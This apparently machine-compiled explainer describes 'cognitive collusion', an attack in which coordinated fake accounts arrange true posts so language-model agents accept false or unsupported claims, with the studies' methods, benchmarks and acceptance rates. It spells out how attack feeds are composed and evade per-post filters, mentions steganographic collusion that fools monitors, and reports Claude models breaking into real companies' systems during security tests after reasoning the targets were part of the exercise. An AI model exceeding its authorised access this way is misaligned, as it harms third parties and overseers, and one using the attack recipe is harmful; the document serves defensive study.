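# Detecting and mitigating narrative-based collusion among language-model agents

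## Language-model agents, shared feeds and collusion

Cognitive collusion is a way of misleading an AI system with true statements. Coordinated accounts publish individually accurate posts, choosing and ordering them so that a system reading them together infers a false or unsupported conclusion. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) introduced the term. The attack threatens language-model agents that read public posts and report what they find.

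### Agents and pipelines

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. A language-model agent connects such a model to tools, such as a search engine or a mail account, and lets the model choose the steps for a task. Older software agents followed predefined rules and recognised a limited range of patterns (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM agents security duality*), whereas a language model lets one agent handle many tasks without retraining. A user can therefore ask what happened at the station this morning and get a paragraph drawn from forty posts. No predefined rule determines how those posts relate to one another, so the model supplies any connections the posts leave open.

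An agent's feed is the ordered set of posts it reads. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He et al., 2026) names two commercial products that read such feeds. It describes Grok Bot as able to search posts on X (formerly Twitter), read timelines and summarise activity there, and Reddit's AI search as summarising posts and comments from many communities into answers that users can share elsewhere. The companies' own pages agree with this description where they cover the same ground. According to xAI's developer documentation, *X Search*, Grok can search X by keyword, meaning or user, fetch whole threads and analyse the posts it finds. *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), a news page from SpaceXSI, Grok's present maker (SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026), dates a tighter integration between Grok Bot and X to 29 August 2026. Reddit (2025) told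 investors that over 75 million people a week searched the site in the third quarter of 2025, a figure that covers all searches on Reddit, not only those that use AI answers.

Often one agent reads the posts and another talks to the user. Pydantic's *X Search*, the documentation for a software library for building agents, gives an example in which an agent running on a Claude model delegates its searches of X to a subordinate agent running on a Grok model. Nous Research's *X (Twitter) Search* describes a similar arrangement for Hermes, an open-source assistant that can call on Grok for a broad synthesis of public posts. The same page warns that an answer from the search tool never proves that an action on X, such as publishing a post, took place, and that the agent must consult X's own interface to confirm it. The warning does not address how far the assistant should trust the synthesis as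 an account of events.

Most of the measurements on cognitive collusion come from a pipeline built by Hu, He and colleagues, a chain in which one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In the main experiments, five analyst agents, which are separate runs of the same model, read the same feed. Each analyst first reports the central claim it takes from the posts, whether it judges that claim true, its reasons and its confidence. The analyst sees the target claim, the conclusion that the attackers want it to accept, only after this report is fixed. It then answers whether the feed supports the target claim. A judge agent receives the feed and the five reports and makes the final decision. In a deployed system, a person might replace the judge.

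This order of steps keeps the target claim out of the first report. It also means that the "acceptance" figures in these experiments measure whether an analyst endorses the claim when asked directly, which is a little weaker than spreading a rumour unprompted.

Before it studied this attack, the same group had asked why an error survives as it passes from one agent to the next. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, argued that when other agents accept one agent's invented information as valid, repeated exchanges reinforce it and make it hard to detect. The paper included no experiment on this point. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, cautions that a failure in such a system need not come from the interaction between agents. Showing that it does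 requires comparing the outcome with and without the interaction. By that standard, a single analyst that accepts a false claim shows a weakness of one reader facing a composed feed. Only the experiments with votes and judges provide evidence about interaction between readers.

### Forms of collusion

Agents collude when they coordinate to pursue a hidden objective or to manipulate an outcome. The known forms differ in what carries the coordination.

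*Lying with Truths* reports that most research on colluding agents concerns secret channels, typically steganography, which hides one message inside another that looks innocent. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two compromised agents exchange a message that follows the system's protocol, and a monitor that reads it finds nothing wrong because it cannot recover the hidden content.

Agents can also coordinate through their actions, without exchanging messages. Two sellers' pricing agents might each learn that undercutting the other brings retaliation, so both keep prices high. Agents that assign tasks could favour one another in the same way. Hu and colleagues cite work from as early as 2020 in which quite simple learning agents sustained collusive strategies over repeated interactions.

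A third way is for several agents to repeat the same false claim, as when five accounts all announce that an open bridge is closed. They coordinate by repeating the claim, which makes a single made-up claim look like five separate reports.

Cognitive collusion works through the selection and arrangement of true statements in public. *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack from text to pictures. Its example pairs a photograph of residents waiting for help with one of a rescue boat departing. Both photographs are authentic, but if the feed omits the evacuation that took place in between, together they suggest that the rescuers abandoned the residents.

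Investigators can find evidence of other kinds of collusion and deception by searching messages for hidden content, comparing prices with what competition would produce, or checking a false claim against the record. In the boat example, there is no secret message or false caption to find, and the only false thing is the conclusion the reader drew. The colluders also don't need to be inside the victim's system, since their posts reach it through an ordinary public channel. Methods that inspect messages between agents inside a system therefore have little to examine.

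### Sybil accounts and checking items singly

A Sybil account is one of many identities that a single operator runs and presents as separate people. In all three studies of cognitive collusion, attackers spread their posts over such identities. The text experiments simulated the publishers and created no live accounts. Seven posts from seven publishers look to an analyst agent like the work of seven observers, even though one operator chose them all. A platform that examines any one of the accounts sees what looks like a user who posted something accurate.

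Platforms and developers usually begin with filters that check items individually. This suits posts, which arrive one at a time, each with an author, a date and often a fact that somebody can look up. If a post fails a check, the platform can label or remove it. Most of the established defences against visual misinformation that Hu, Wei and colleagues review work this way. They look for manipulated images, test whether a caption fits its picture, or recover a photograph's original context. Filters against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in the material it reads, can also check items one by one. These filters are worth having because attacking with fabricated posts is easier than attacking with true ones, and a pipeline without filters is open to fabricated posts.

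The number of checks required is another part of the explanation. Checking each post in a feed of seven takes seven checks, but the feed contains 120 groups of two or more posts, including 21 pairs. Any of these groups might suggest a conclusion that its posts do not establish, and the number of groups roughly doubles with every post added. Checking them all is impractical, so a defence that looks at combinations must first decide which conclusions are worth testing.

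A perfect fact-checker that judged posts one at a time would remove nothing from a cognitive collusion attack, because the attack by construction contains nothing false. Most of the attack feeds in *VisualMontage* appear to meet this condition. A separate model audited each finished feed, checking that the images and captions were faithful and that no single post pushed the reader far towards the target claim, and it passed 92.65% of them. The rest, about one feed in fourteen, broke the attack's own rules, and a filter of similar quality might catch those. The auditor was Claude Haiku 5.5, which was also one of the study's twelve victim models, and a model's audit is weaker evidence than a check by people.

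### The measures

Papers in this literature commonly report how often the attack works and how well a detector identifies the feeds that carry it. A small invented example illustrates both measures.

Suppose an analyst agent reads each of five misleading feeds in five separate runs, and accepts the target claim in 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1 of the runs on the respective feeds. Its acceptance rate, which the papers call the attack success rate, is 18/25, or 72%. A majority vote over the five runs on each feed would accept the claim on four of the five feeds, or 80%, so a rate per run and a rate per claim are not directly comparable. In the largest text experiment, the attack success rate for each model is calculated over 5,450 runs, five for each of 1,090 target claims.

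An agent may accept a claim for reasons unrelated to the attack, so an acceptance rate also needs a baseline. *VisualMontage* reports two. When shown a false claim without any posts, commercial models accepted it 0.45% of the time on average, and open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) accepted it 1.89% of the time. When the models were given frames from the full video in their original order, the averages rose to 7.61% and 9.01%. With the composed feeds, the averages exceeded 60% in both groups, so neither the claim alone nor the ordinary footage explains most of the acceptances.

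The example also includes five ordinary feeds and a detector that gives every feed a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The misleading feeds score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and the ordinary ones score 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The detector raises an alarm at 0.5 or above.

| Measure | Question it answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (recall) | What share of the misleading feeds set off the alarm? | 3 of 5, or 60% |
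| False-positive rate | What share of the ordinary feeds set it off? | 1 of 5, or 20% |
| Precision | What share of the alarms are right? | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| AUROC | How often does a misleading feed outscore an ordinary one? | 21.5 of 25 pairs, or 0.86 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of all possible pairs of one misleading and one ordinary feed in which the misleading feed scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Here the misleading feeds at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each score higher than all five ordinary feeds. The feed at 0.4 scores higher than three and ties with one, and the feed at 0.3 scores higher than three. A detector that guessed would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show whether any threshold would be good enough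 in use.

Precision is the figure most likely to mislead, because it depends on how common the attack is. Half the feeds in the example are misleading, and precision is 75%. If the same detector ran at the same threshold on 1,000 feeds of which 10 were misleading, it would catch 6 of them and raise 198 false alarms among the 990 ordinary feeds. Precision would drop to about 3%, while the AUROC would stay the same.

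AUROC also depends on the choice of comparison group. A detector may separate misleading feeds from randomly sampled news very well but fail to separate them from feeds composed by the same method around a true claim. A score of 0.86 therefore means little unless the reader knows which feeds served as the comparison group.

### Who produced the evidence

The direct measurements come from one research group in the School of Computer Science and Informatics at the University of Liverpool, with a co-author at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Hu and colleagues posted *Lying with Truths* in January 2026 as a preprint (a paper put online without waiting for peer review) and published it in July 2026 in the peer-reviewed proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The group's other two papers, the longer text study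 by Hu, He and colleagues and *VisualMontage*, are preprints from November 2026.

The two text papers are best counted as one body of data. They share a procedure for composing feeds, which the group calls Generative Montage, and a benchmark drawn from rumours on Twitter. Their main results are also nearly the same, with average acceptance of 74.4% for commercial models in both papers and, for open-weight models, 70.6% in the conference paper and 70.3% in the preprint. The preprint lists fourteen models from four families (GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek), which is a more careful description than the "14 LLM families" in the conference abstract. *VisualMontage* tests whether the effect extends beyond the first setting by using new material and newer models, but it is still the same group testing its own attack. Neither November paper includes a Grok model among its victims or tests Reddit's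 search.

Yang and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and Nanyang Technological University, open their survey of 197 works with examples that include truthful reports steering a group towards a false belief. This shows that researchers outside Liverpool treat the threat as a real category, but the survey adds no measurement because it did not rerun the attack. Other groups can rerun it, since the Liverpool researchers have put the code and data for both text studies online.

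## Cognitive collusion: true statements arranged to support a false claim

Anyone who reruns this attack or builds a defence against it first has to decide what counts as a success. The Liverpool group has used two definitions. In January 2026, it required that the agent end up believing something false. In November, for its longer text study, it required only that the agent accept something the posts do not establish. Both definitions cover plain falsehoods, but only the second covers unsettled rumours. A defender using the first definition needs to know whether a claim is false, while one using the second needs to know whether the posts establish it.

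### The first victim

Both text papers use the same example. In January 2015, gunmen attacked the Paris office of the satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. They killed journalists inside, then killed Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, outside. The target claim is that Merabet was the first victim.

The feed's seven posts together report that the attack began, that Merabet was near the building and confronted the attackers, that a hashtag with his name spread, and that he died. None gives the order of the deaths. An analyst agent read the feed, reported a confidence of 0.92 in its own reading, and accepted the target claim because the timeline suggested an early encounter. The other four analysts and the judge agent also accepted it.

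Merabet appears early in the account and is dead by the end of it. The analyst inferred from his early appearance that he also died early. But all seven posts would be true under either of two sequences of events. In one, the gunmen shoot Merabet as they arrive and then go inside. In the other, Merabet is nearby when the attack begins, the gunmen kill people inside, and he dies as they leave. A reader cannot tell from the posts which one happened.

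### Local truth and global lie

Hu and colleagues defined the attack in January by two conditions. The first is local truth, which means that every piece of evidence e used in the attack must be certainly true given what really happened. Formally, P(e | G*) = 1, where G* is the real course of events, including which events caused which.

The second condition, the global lie, concerns the reader. Call the false claim H_f, the true account H_r and the whole set of evidence E. The condition holds when

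P(H_f | E) > P(H_r | E),

where both probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief after reading. The attack succeeds when true evidence leaves the agent more convinced of the false claim than of the true account.

The paper models the agent as an approximate Bayesian reasoner, whose belief in a hypothesis is proportional to its prior belief multiplied by how well the hypothesis seems to predict the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent starts out thinking that somebody inside the building is four times as likely as Merabet to have died first. It reads the feed and mistakenly judges that posts like these would be eight times as likely if Merabet had died first. The odds on the false claim, that Merabet died first, rise from 1/4 to 8 × 1/4 = 2, so the agent now thinks it twice as likely as the truth.

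The agent's mistake is multiplying by eight. The colluders chose the posts because they point to Merabet, and they would have chosen the same posts whatever the order of deaths. A reader who knew this would multiply by one and stay at 1/4. If passers-by had written the posts, so much attention to Merabet might be weak evidence about the order. The agent gets a wrong answer from correct posts because it misjudges how those posts reached it.

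The global lie is defined by comparing two probabilities, so an agent that gives the false claim a probability of 0.2 and the true account 0.1, and is undecided about the rest, meets the definition without being ready to assert either. The definition also doesn't require a change in belief, so an agent that already believed the falsehood would meet it even if the feed had no effect. The experiments recorded each analyst's verdict on the target claim alone, not the two probabilities, so the acceptance rate is a proxy for the global lie.

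Local truth also needs a proxy, because nobody can observe G* directly. The group used threads labelled "true" or "non-rumour" from PHEME, a collection of Twitter threads about real news events. A language model wrote new posts for the feeds from those threads, and a second model pass checked the posts against their sources. "True" in these experiments therefore means that a model could trace the post to a tweet with one of those two labels. That is a reasonable standard for a study of this size, though it is weaker than P(e | G*) = 1.

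### From a false claim to an unsupported one

In November Hu and colleagues kept the requirement that every post be true, now worded as consistency with the record of the event, and replaced the second condition. Write E for the selected source evidence, F for the feed composed from it, and h* for the target claim. The attack now succeeds when

E ⊭ h* and a(F, h*) = 1.

The first part means that the evidence does not entail the claim, so all of the evidence could be true and the claim still false. One counterexample is enough to prove this, and in the Merabet case the counterexample is the history in which he dies last. The second part means that the agent endorses the claim after reading the feed.

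Any false claim passes this new test if the evidence is true, because the real world is then a case in which the evidence holds and the claim fails. A claim can also pass when it is true, or when nobody knows whether it is true, because the posts may still fail to establish it.

| Target claim | January test (false belief) | November test (missing support) |
|---|---|---|
| False | Can be met | Can be met |
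| True, but the posts do not establish it | Not met | Can be met |
| Unsettled, and the posts do not establish it | Cannot be applied | Can be met |
| True, and the posts establish it | Not met | Not met |

The new test helps defenders mainly because it does not require knowing what happened. In the first hours after an attack, there may be no reliable account of who died first, so a monitor that looks for false conclusions has nothing to check the analyst's report against. A monitor using the new test needs only the posts and the claim to determine that the seven posts do not establish who died first.

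The new test also treats a lucky guess as an error. Suppose Merabet had in fact died first. Under the January definition there would be no attack, because the agent would have ended up with a true belief, but under the November definition the agent would still have made the same error. The November definition is better for a system people rely on, because the habit that produced a correct report this time will produce a false one when the order of events is different.

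An entailment test is too strict for evidence that is good but inconclusive. An agent that sees smoke, sirens and a fire engine outside a shop is right to report a probable fire, but those signs do not entail one, and a yes-or-no verdict cannot express how likely it is. The result also depends on how much background knowledge the test allows. In an example from the November paper, an accurate post reporting eleven deaths establishes the count by itself, whereas a plane's rapid descent follows only from several altitude readings, and only if they belong to the same aircraft. The formula does not specify whether the reader may assume that they do. A deployed system would probably need a graded test of whether the posts make a claim likely enough to report, given the harm a mistake would do.

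*VisualMontage*, the image study from the same month, kept the older requirement. It checks each claim against the source video, labels it false, true or unresolved, and uses only claims that the video contradicts as targets. Its acceptance rates therefore measure belief in false claims, while those in the text studies measure belief in unsupported claims.

### Who colludes

The group named the attackers' roles after film-making jobs, drawing in particular on the Kuleshov effect, in which viewers read different emotions into the same neutral face depending on the images around it. A Writer drafts an account from true reports, and an Editor divides it into posts and arranges them. A Director checks the work of both against the sources, judges how strongly it suggests the target claim, and sends back whatever falls short. Publishers then release the posts under separate identities.

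Hu and colleagues call these four roles explicit colluders because they deceive on purpose. The paper also describes implicit colluders, which spread the false claim because they believe it. Examples include an analyst that tells its user that Merabet died first and a judge that approves the report.

The second group does not seem to collude in any ordinary sense. Collusion normally involves coordination towards a shared aim, and the five analysts, which ran separately, had neither. They also do not fit the paper's own definition of a colluder as an agent that maximises belief in the fabricated claim, because they were trying to get the order of deaths right, although they failed.

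The best argument for the label is that a sincere report can do more for the false claim than the colluders could do themselves, because a downstream reader may trust an analyst's conclusion more than the raw posts. The January paper goes further and assumes in its model that belief in the claim tends to certainty as such reports accumulate. Its own examples include an exception, a case from the 2014 shooting in Ottawa in which four of five analysts accepted the target claim but the judge rejected it.

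The label could also mislead a defender about the remedy. Suspending the publishers' accounts stops the people who composed the feed, but if the defender suspends an honest analyst instead, the publishers can keep posting and the analyst's replacement will read the same posts. The analyst needs a way to notice the missing link, and its readers need a correction. In November, Hu and colleagues distinguished the two roles more clearly, using "collusion" for the deliberate work of coordinated producers and "narrative overfitting" for the reader's unsupported synthesis.

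### Lying, poisoned documents, paltering and selection

*Lying with Truths* is, strictly speaking, a paradoxical title, because lying means stating something you believe to be false, and none of the seven posts contains such a statement. However, the Sybil accounts misrepresent the source of the posts, even when everything the posts say about the attack is accurate. A platform that prohibits fake accounts can act on that misrepresentation without disputing the content of the posts.

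Cognitive collusion works without poisoned documents or tampering with the model. A poisoned document contains false content or hidden instructions and is planted where an agent will retrieve it. Anyone who finds the document can show what is wrong with it. Other attacks tamper with the model so that a chosen trigger produces a chosen output. In *VisualMontage*, the attacker cannot change the victim's parameters or instructions, and does not query the victim while composing the feed.

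The human practice most similar to cognitive collusion is paltering, the use of truthful statements to mislead. *Artful paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) examined its risks and rewards, and Hu and colleagues cite it as a precedent. For example, a seller who is asked whether a car has had engine trouble might reply that it started first time this morning. The reply is true, but it invites a conclusion that the seller knows is wrong. The colluders use the Merabet posts in the same way.

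The buyer knows who is speaking, knows that the seller wants a sale, and can ask again, whereas an analyst agent sees posts from several apparent strangers with no visible stake. The seller's whole misleading suggestion is also in a single sentence, where a careful listener can catch it, while the suggestion about Merabet comes from reading several posts together.

Honest selective reporting is harder to distinguish from the attack, because all reporting is selective. A local journalist might post that an officer confronted the gunmen and, some hours later, that he had died. If enough people posted this way, an agent could see the same seven posts and draw the same wrong conclusion. The feed would meet both the local truth and global lie conditions, since neither depends on anyone's intentions. The colluders' feed is an attack because they chose the posts to produce that conclusion, and the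 text of the posts might not reveal why they were chosen.

### Unsettled rumours, lone authors and near-statements

The January paper's definition requires a fabricated claim, but according to its main text, the targets come from rumours labelled "false" and "unverified". An appendix mentions only "false" ones, but the November paper confirms that the targets include both. An unverified rumour may be true, so accepting one is not necessarily a false belief. One target is the claim that police in Ferguson, Missouri, were running a smear campaign against Michael Brown, the teenager whom an officer had shot dead. This claim is about motive and may never be settled. The January paper nevertheless lists the ground truth as "no" for this claim and the five other examples it illustrates. The November version drops the ground-truth column and calls all six targets rumours, which is a safer description.

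According to the January paper, the experimenters asked each analyst whether it believed the target claim, but according to the November paper, they asked whether the feed supported it. An agent with good independent reasons to believe a rumour should answer yes to the first question and no to the second. For unsettled rumours, then, only the second question tests for the error that the November paper defines.

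A lone author with one account could publish all seven Merabet posts as a thread. The posts would be true, the claim would lack support, and an agent might accept it, but nobody would be colluding. The experiments are closer to this case than the word "collusion" suggests. In the main text study one model, GPT-4.1-mini, played Writer, Editor and Director, and in the image study a single adversary runs all the publishers. The group also tested a version in which one prompt covered all three production roles, and treated it as a weaker form of the same attack (acceptance on the *Charlie Hebdo* targets was 26.8%, against 77.0% for the full procedure). It makes more sense to read "coordinated" as describing how the posts fit together than how many people or models produced them. A lone author who uses one account is paltering in public. Checking whether the posts support the claim would work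 equally well in both cases, whereas a search for linked accounts would miss the lone author.

Some posts come very close to stating the target. The January paper's account of the Merabet feed includes a description of him as "the first to confront the attackers". Being first to confront gunmen is not the same as being first to die, but a reader needs only a small inference to get from one to the other. In the Ottawa example, the target is that the suspect was a convert to Islam, and the draft mentions reports of a conversion. An agent that accepts this claim has made the more familiar mistake of treating hearsay as settled, and has hardly had to connect separate facts.

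The text studies exclude source items that state the target outright, but not items that nearly state it. *VisualMontage* also limits how much any one post may contribute. Its "singleton load" is the largest rise in support for the target that any single post produces when a model reads it alone, compared with reading no posts. With invented numbers, if the "first to confront" post produces the largest rise, taking a model's support for the Merabet claim from 0.05 to 0.45, the load is 0.40, and a limit of 0.20 would exclude the feed. The limit keeps the study closer to its subject, the combined effect of posts. However, the result depends on the model used, so a post might pass with one model and fail with another. The support score also comes from the model's stated confidence, which the paper does not treat as a calibrated probability.

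### The same error without an attacker

An agent can also draw an unsupported conclusion without anyone trying to induce it. In the introduction to their November paper, Hu and colleagues describe a Claude agent that inferred a real company was part of an authorised exercise because the company's name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were accessible from the exercise network. Their source, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security evaluations.

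The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. Kumari's *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the simulated company, found a real company with the same name on the internet, assumed it was part of the exercise and broke in. This happened in four runs. In two of them, the model acknowledged that the target appeared real but reasoned that it must still be part of the exercise.

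This was not cognitive collusion, because there was no target claim and nobody arranged the evidence. The case also fails local truth. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration made that false. If it had been true, any system the model could reach would have been inside the simulation, whatever its name, so the model's first step was close to a valid deduction from a false premise. The agent in the Merabet case, by contrast, had only true premises and added the missing link itself.

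The resemblance is closer in the two runs where the model saw signs of a real company but kept its conclusion. Such signs led another model to stop. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that an internal research model, working under the same false assurance, compromised a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise.

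In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a third party's machine. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it described the machine as a purpose-built target in 79% of its answers and as a genuine system included in the exercise in the other 21%. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, which can lead a model to a false conclusion even when nobody is trying to mislead it. A monitor for unsupported conclusions should therefore flag all of these incidents, but a flag alone would not show that somebody had planted the evidence.

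## Narrative overfitting: how often agents accept the unstated link

Narrative overfitting is treating an inferred connection between true statements as if the statements had established it. The name comes from machine learning, where a model overfits when it learns chance features of its training data as if they were general patterns. An agent that overfits a narrative settles on an account more specific than its evidence supports. Inferring the connection is harmless by itself. An analyst agent that read the seven *Charlie Hebdo* posts could correctly report that Merabet might have been the first to die. The mistake would be to change "might have been" to "was" without new evidence.

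### Filling the gaps in a story

Hu and colleagues take the idea from research on how people understand stories. A text leaves many connections unstated, and readers supply them to build a situation model, a mental picture of who did what, where, when and why. Most people who read that a waiter dropped a tray and that the manager came out of the kitchen will assume that the noise brought her out. The habit is useful because such assumptions are often right.

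Pennington and Hastie applied a similar idea to juries. Their story model, tested in *Explaining the evidence* (1992), holds that jurors arrange testimony into a story and choose the verdict that fits it. Hu and colleagues cite this work and later experiments by Simon and colleagues as evidence that a coherent explanation can affect how people rate individual arguments as well as their verdict, so a fact can come to look stronger because it fits the story.

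People also see causes that their observations do not justify, a tendency that Matute, Blanco and colleagues discuss in *Illusions of causality* (2015). Somebody who takes a remedy for a cold and feels better within the week may credit the remedy, although the cold would have passed anyway. In January, Hu and colleagues linked such illusions to skewed sampling. The person with the cold has seen many recoveries with the remedy but has few weeks without it for comparison. Colluders deliberately skew the sample in a composed feed by choosing which true posts the agent sees. Hu and colleagues also cite studies in which language models confidently claimed that one event caused another because the two were correlated, or merely because one came first.

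The research closest to the definition is on source monitoring, the ability to distinguish what one was told from what one inferred. An agent that kept the two apart could still use a plausible connection to decide what to look up next, without reporting the connection as a finding.

None of this shows that language models go wrong for the same reason jurors do. The experiments recorded verdicts, stated reasons and stated confidence, and a model's stated reasons may not describe the process that produced its verdict. The acceptance rates do not depend on whether the psychological explanation is correct.

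### Six events and 1,090 rumours

To measure the error, the group needed real events with both true posts and unproven claims. It adapted the PHEME collection of Twitter threads into a benchmark called CoPHEME, leaving out three of the nine events because they had too few posts. For each target claim, GPT-4.1-mini composed a feed out of true material from the same event. Fourteen models each judged the feed in five separate runs, following the two stages described earlier, and wrote an open report before they saw the target claim.

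| Event | True items | Rumour targets | Mean acceptance, proprietary models | Mean acceptance, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Charlie Hebdo* attack | 1,814 | 265 | 78.0% | 69.3% |
| Sydney café siege | 1,081 | 140 | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Ferguson protests | 869 | 274 | 68.3% | 64.6% |
| Ottawa shooting | 749 | 141 | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Germanwings crash | 325 | 144 | 64.7% | 61.4% |
| Putin's absence from public view | 112 | 126 | 51.8% | 54.5% |
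| All events | 4,950 | 1,090 | 74.4% | 70.3% |

Acceptance rates were above 65% for twelve of the fourteen models. They ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku, a much wider spread than the gap between the two group averages. The January paper's slightly higher average for the open-weight group, 70.6%, looks like an error, because both papers give the same rates for the group's six models.

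When GPT-4.1-mini read the feeds it had written, it accepted 72.7% of the targets, slightly below the average for proprietary models. An attacker therefore doesn't seem to need the victim's own model to write a feed that misleads the victim.

Acceptance was lowest for the two events with the fewest true items, possibly because the composer had less to choose from. Six events are too few to test this, and the events differ in other ways. In the illustrated Putin case, the target claim was that journalists had been told not to leave Moscow because a major Kremlin announcement was pending. The feed had only three posts, and the analyst replied that there was no credible evidence of an imminent announcement. Two of the five analysts accepted the claim.

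In two of the answers that accepted a claim, the analyst attributed its own inference to the sources. In the Sydney case, one analyst saw posts about people visible in a café and a count of 13, and concluded that there were 13 hostages. Its reason was that "Multiple sources indicate 13 hostages", but the posts gave 13 as a count of individuals, some of whom might not have been hostages. In the Germanwings case, posts reported the loss of the radar signal and a timestamp of 9:39 UTC, and the analyst wrote that radar records showed that time. Somebody who read only these answers could not tell that the analysts had inferred the links.

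### How many runs the rates cover

The stated design gives 5,450 runs per model, but the published percentages fit a smaller experiment. With 126 targets, the Putin event should have 630 runs per model. Yet for that event, seven of the eight proprietary models have rates that are multiples of 1/30 (66.7%, 63.3%, 70.0%, 20.0%, 16.7%, 86.7% and 16.7%), which is what five runs on six targets would produce. With 630 runs, only about one rate in twenty would be a multiple of 1/30 by chance.

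The same arithmetic points to 11 targets for Germanwings, 35 for *Charlie Hebdo*, 40 for Ferguson, and 33 each for Sydney and Ottawa. The total is 158, which is also the size of the deduplicated rumour set that Hu and colleagues use in later experiments in the November paper. Neither text paper says that the main results come from that set, so the link is inferred from rounding. If it is right, each model's overall rate is based on about 790 runs.

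The broad result would hold even if the five runs on each claim counted as a single observation, because the sampling error on a rate of 70% over 158 claims would be about seven percentage points either way. Some of the finer comparisons would not hold. For example, the difference on the Putin event between GPT-4.1 at 16.7% and GPT-4.1-mini at 20.0% would be a single run.

### High confidence

Hu and colleagues also report a high-confidence acceptance rate, the share of all runs in which the analyst accepted the target and stated a confidence of at least 0.8. This rate was at least 50% in 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event. The average across the proprietary models ranged from 23.6% on the Putin event to 61.2% on the Ottawa shooting.

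These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the analyst states its confidence in the first report, before it has seen the target. That confidence is in the central claim it has drawn from the posts. An analyst might be 0.9 confident that police had surrounded a café, then accept a hostage count that it would have rated at 0.6. On the Putin event, for example, GPT-4.1's average confidence was 0.90, yet it accepted the target in only 16.7% of runs.

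The image study measures confidence in the verdict on the target itself, so its figures are easier to interpret. In *VisualMontage*, Hu and colleagues found that high-confidence acceptance averaged 41.34% for proprietary models and 64.09% for open-weight ones. Among acceptances, average confidence was 0.83 and 0.89, respectively. Much of the difference between models comes from how they use the confidence scale. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 76.25% of the false claims and was highly confident in nearly all of those acceptances, whereas Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 48.57% but did so with a confidence of at least 0.8 in only 17.61% of all its responses. A rule that forwarded only conclusions with a confidence of at least 0.8 would therefore remove most of Claude Haiku 5.5's errors and almost none of Qwen's. High-confidence acceptance does not measure how many correct conclusions the rule would also remove.

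### The image study and its controls

VisualMontageBench, the benchmark behind the image study, uses 61 videos in eight domains, from emergency response to animated film. Most of the footage of real events comes from public-domain US government archives. A program extracted frames at fixed intervals, without regard to any claim. The researchers specified 620 pairs, each consisting of a video and a claim it contradicts, and the evaluation covers 544 of them. Each feed contained 5 to 12 posts, and twelve vision-language models (models that read images as well as text) judged each claim in five fresh runs.

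Here the model receives the claim together with the feed, without first giving an open report. The question itself could suggest the answer, so the controls are important. The table compares the two baselines given earlier with a third, in which the ordinary frames came in random order.

| What the model saw with the claim | Proprietary mean | Open-weight mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45% | 1.89% |
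| Frames from the whole video, in original order | 7.61% | 9.01% |
| Frames from the whole video, in random order | 7.92% | 8.46% |
| The composed feed | 61.93% | 68.71% |

The first row shows that neither prior belief nor the wording of the question produced the effect. The second row is the more informative control, because anyone who had watched any part of the rescue might find a claim about it plausible. Ordinary footage did raise acceptance, to 18.92% in the worst case (InternVL3.5-14B), but this was far below the level for the composed feeds, so something about the composition misled the models.

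The cause of the gap of more than 50 points between the ordinary and composed feeds is unclear, because the feeds differ in both their frames and the order of those frames. Shuffling the ordinary frames made almost no difference, so a jumbled order alone is not enough to produce the gap. Separating the effect of selection from the effect of order would require shuffling the composed feed's frames. The paper gives two examples of reordering, both using launch recordings. In one, a misleading order of the same frames led a model to accept the false claim. In the other, only two of five responses accepted it. These cases show that order can matter, but not how much of the gap it explains.

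The result also holds without the feeds that broke the attack's own rules. An automated audit passed 504 of the 544 feeds (92.65%). Counting every acceptance of a failed feed as unsuccessful lowers the averages only to 56.89% and 63.28%. Dividing by the pass rate gives acceptance of about 61% and 68% among the feeds that passed, almost the same as for the whole set. The pass rate varied by domain, from 98.02% for emergency response to 78.57% for sports training, so the sports results include a larger share of feeds that a check of individual posts might have stopped.

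Average acceptance was above 55% in all eight domains and highest in emergency response, at 72.71%, so the effect extends to subjects where a false report could do harm. The higher rate does not establish that emergencies are inherently easier to misrepresent, because the domains also differ in video length and the kinds of claims.

### A baseline for the text study

The main text experiment has no equivalent controls. It measured how often agents accepted a rumour after reading a feed composed around it, but not how often they accepted it after reading ordinary posts or nothing at all.

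A later experiment in the November paper partly fills this gap. Hu and colleagues asked three open-weight models for verdicts on 158 rumour targets, with and without a feed. Without posts, Qwen2.5-7B, the only one of the three also in the fourteen-model panel, accepted 5.8% of the claims when told to use its general knowledge and 0.4% when told to judge the evidence and given an empty evidence section. With the composed feeds, it accepted 57.2%. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly. Llama-3.1-8B accepted more claims throughout, including 19.8% without posts when told to use its general knowledge and 89.0% with a feed.

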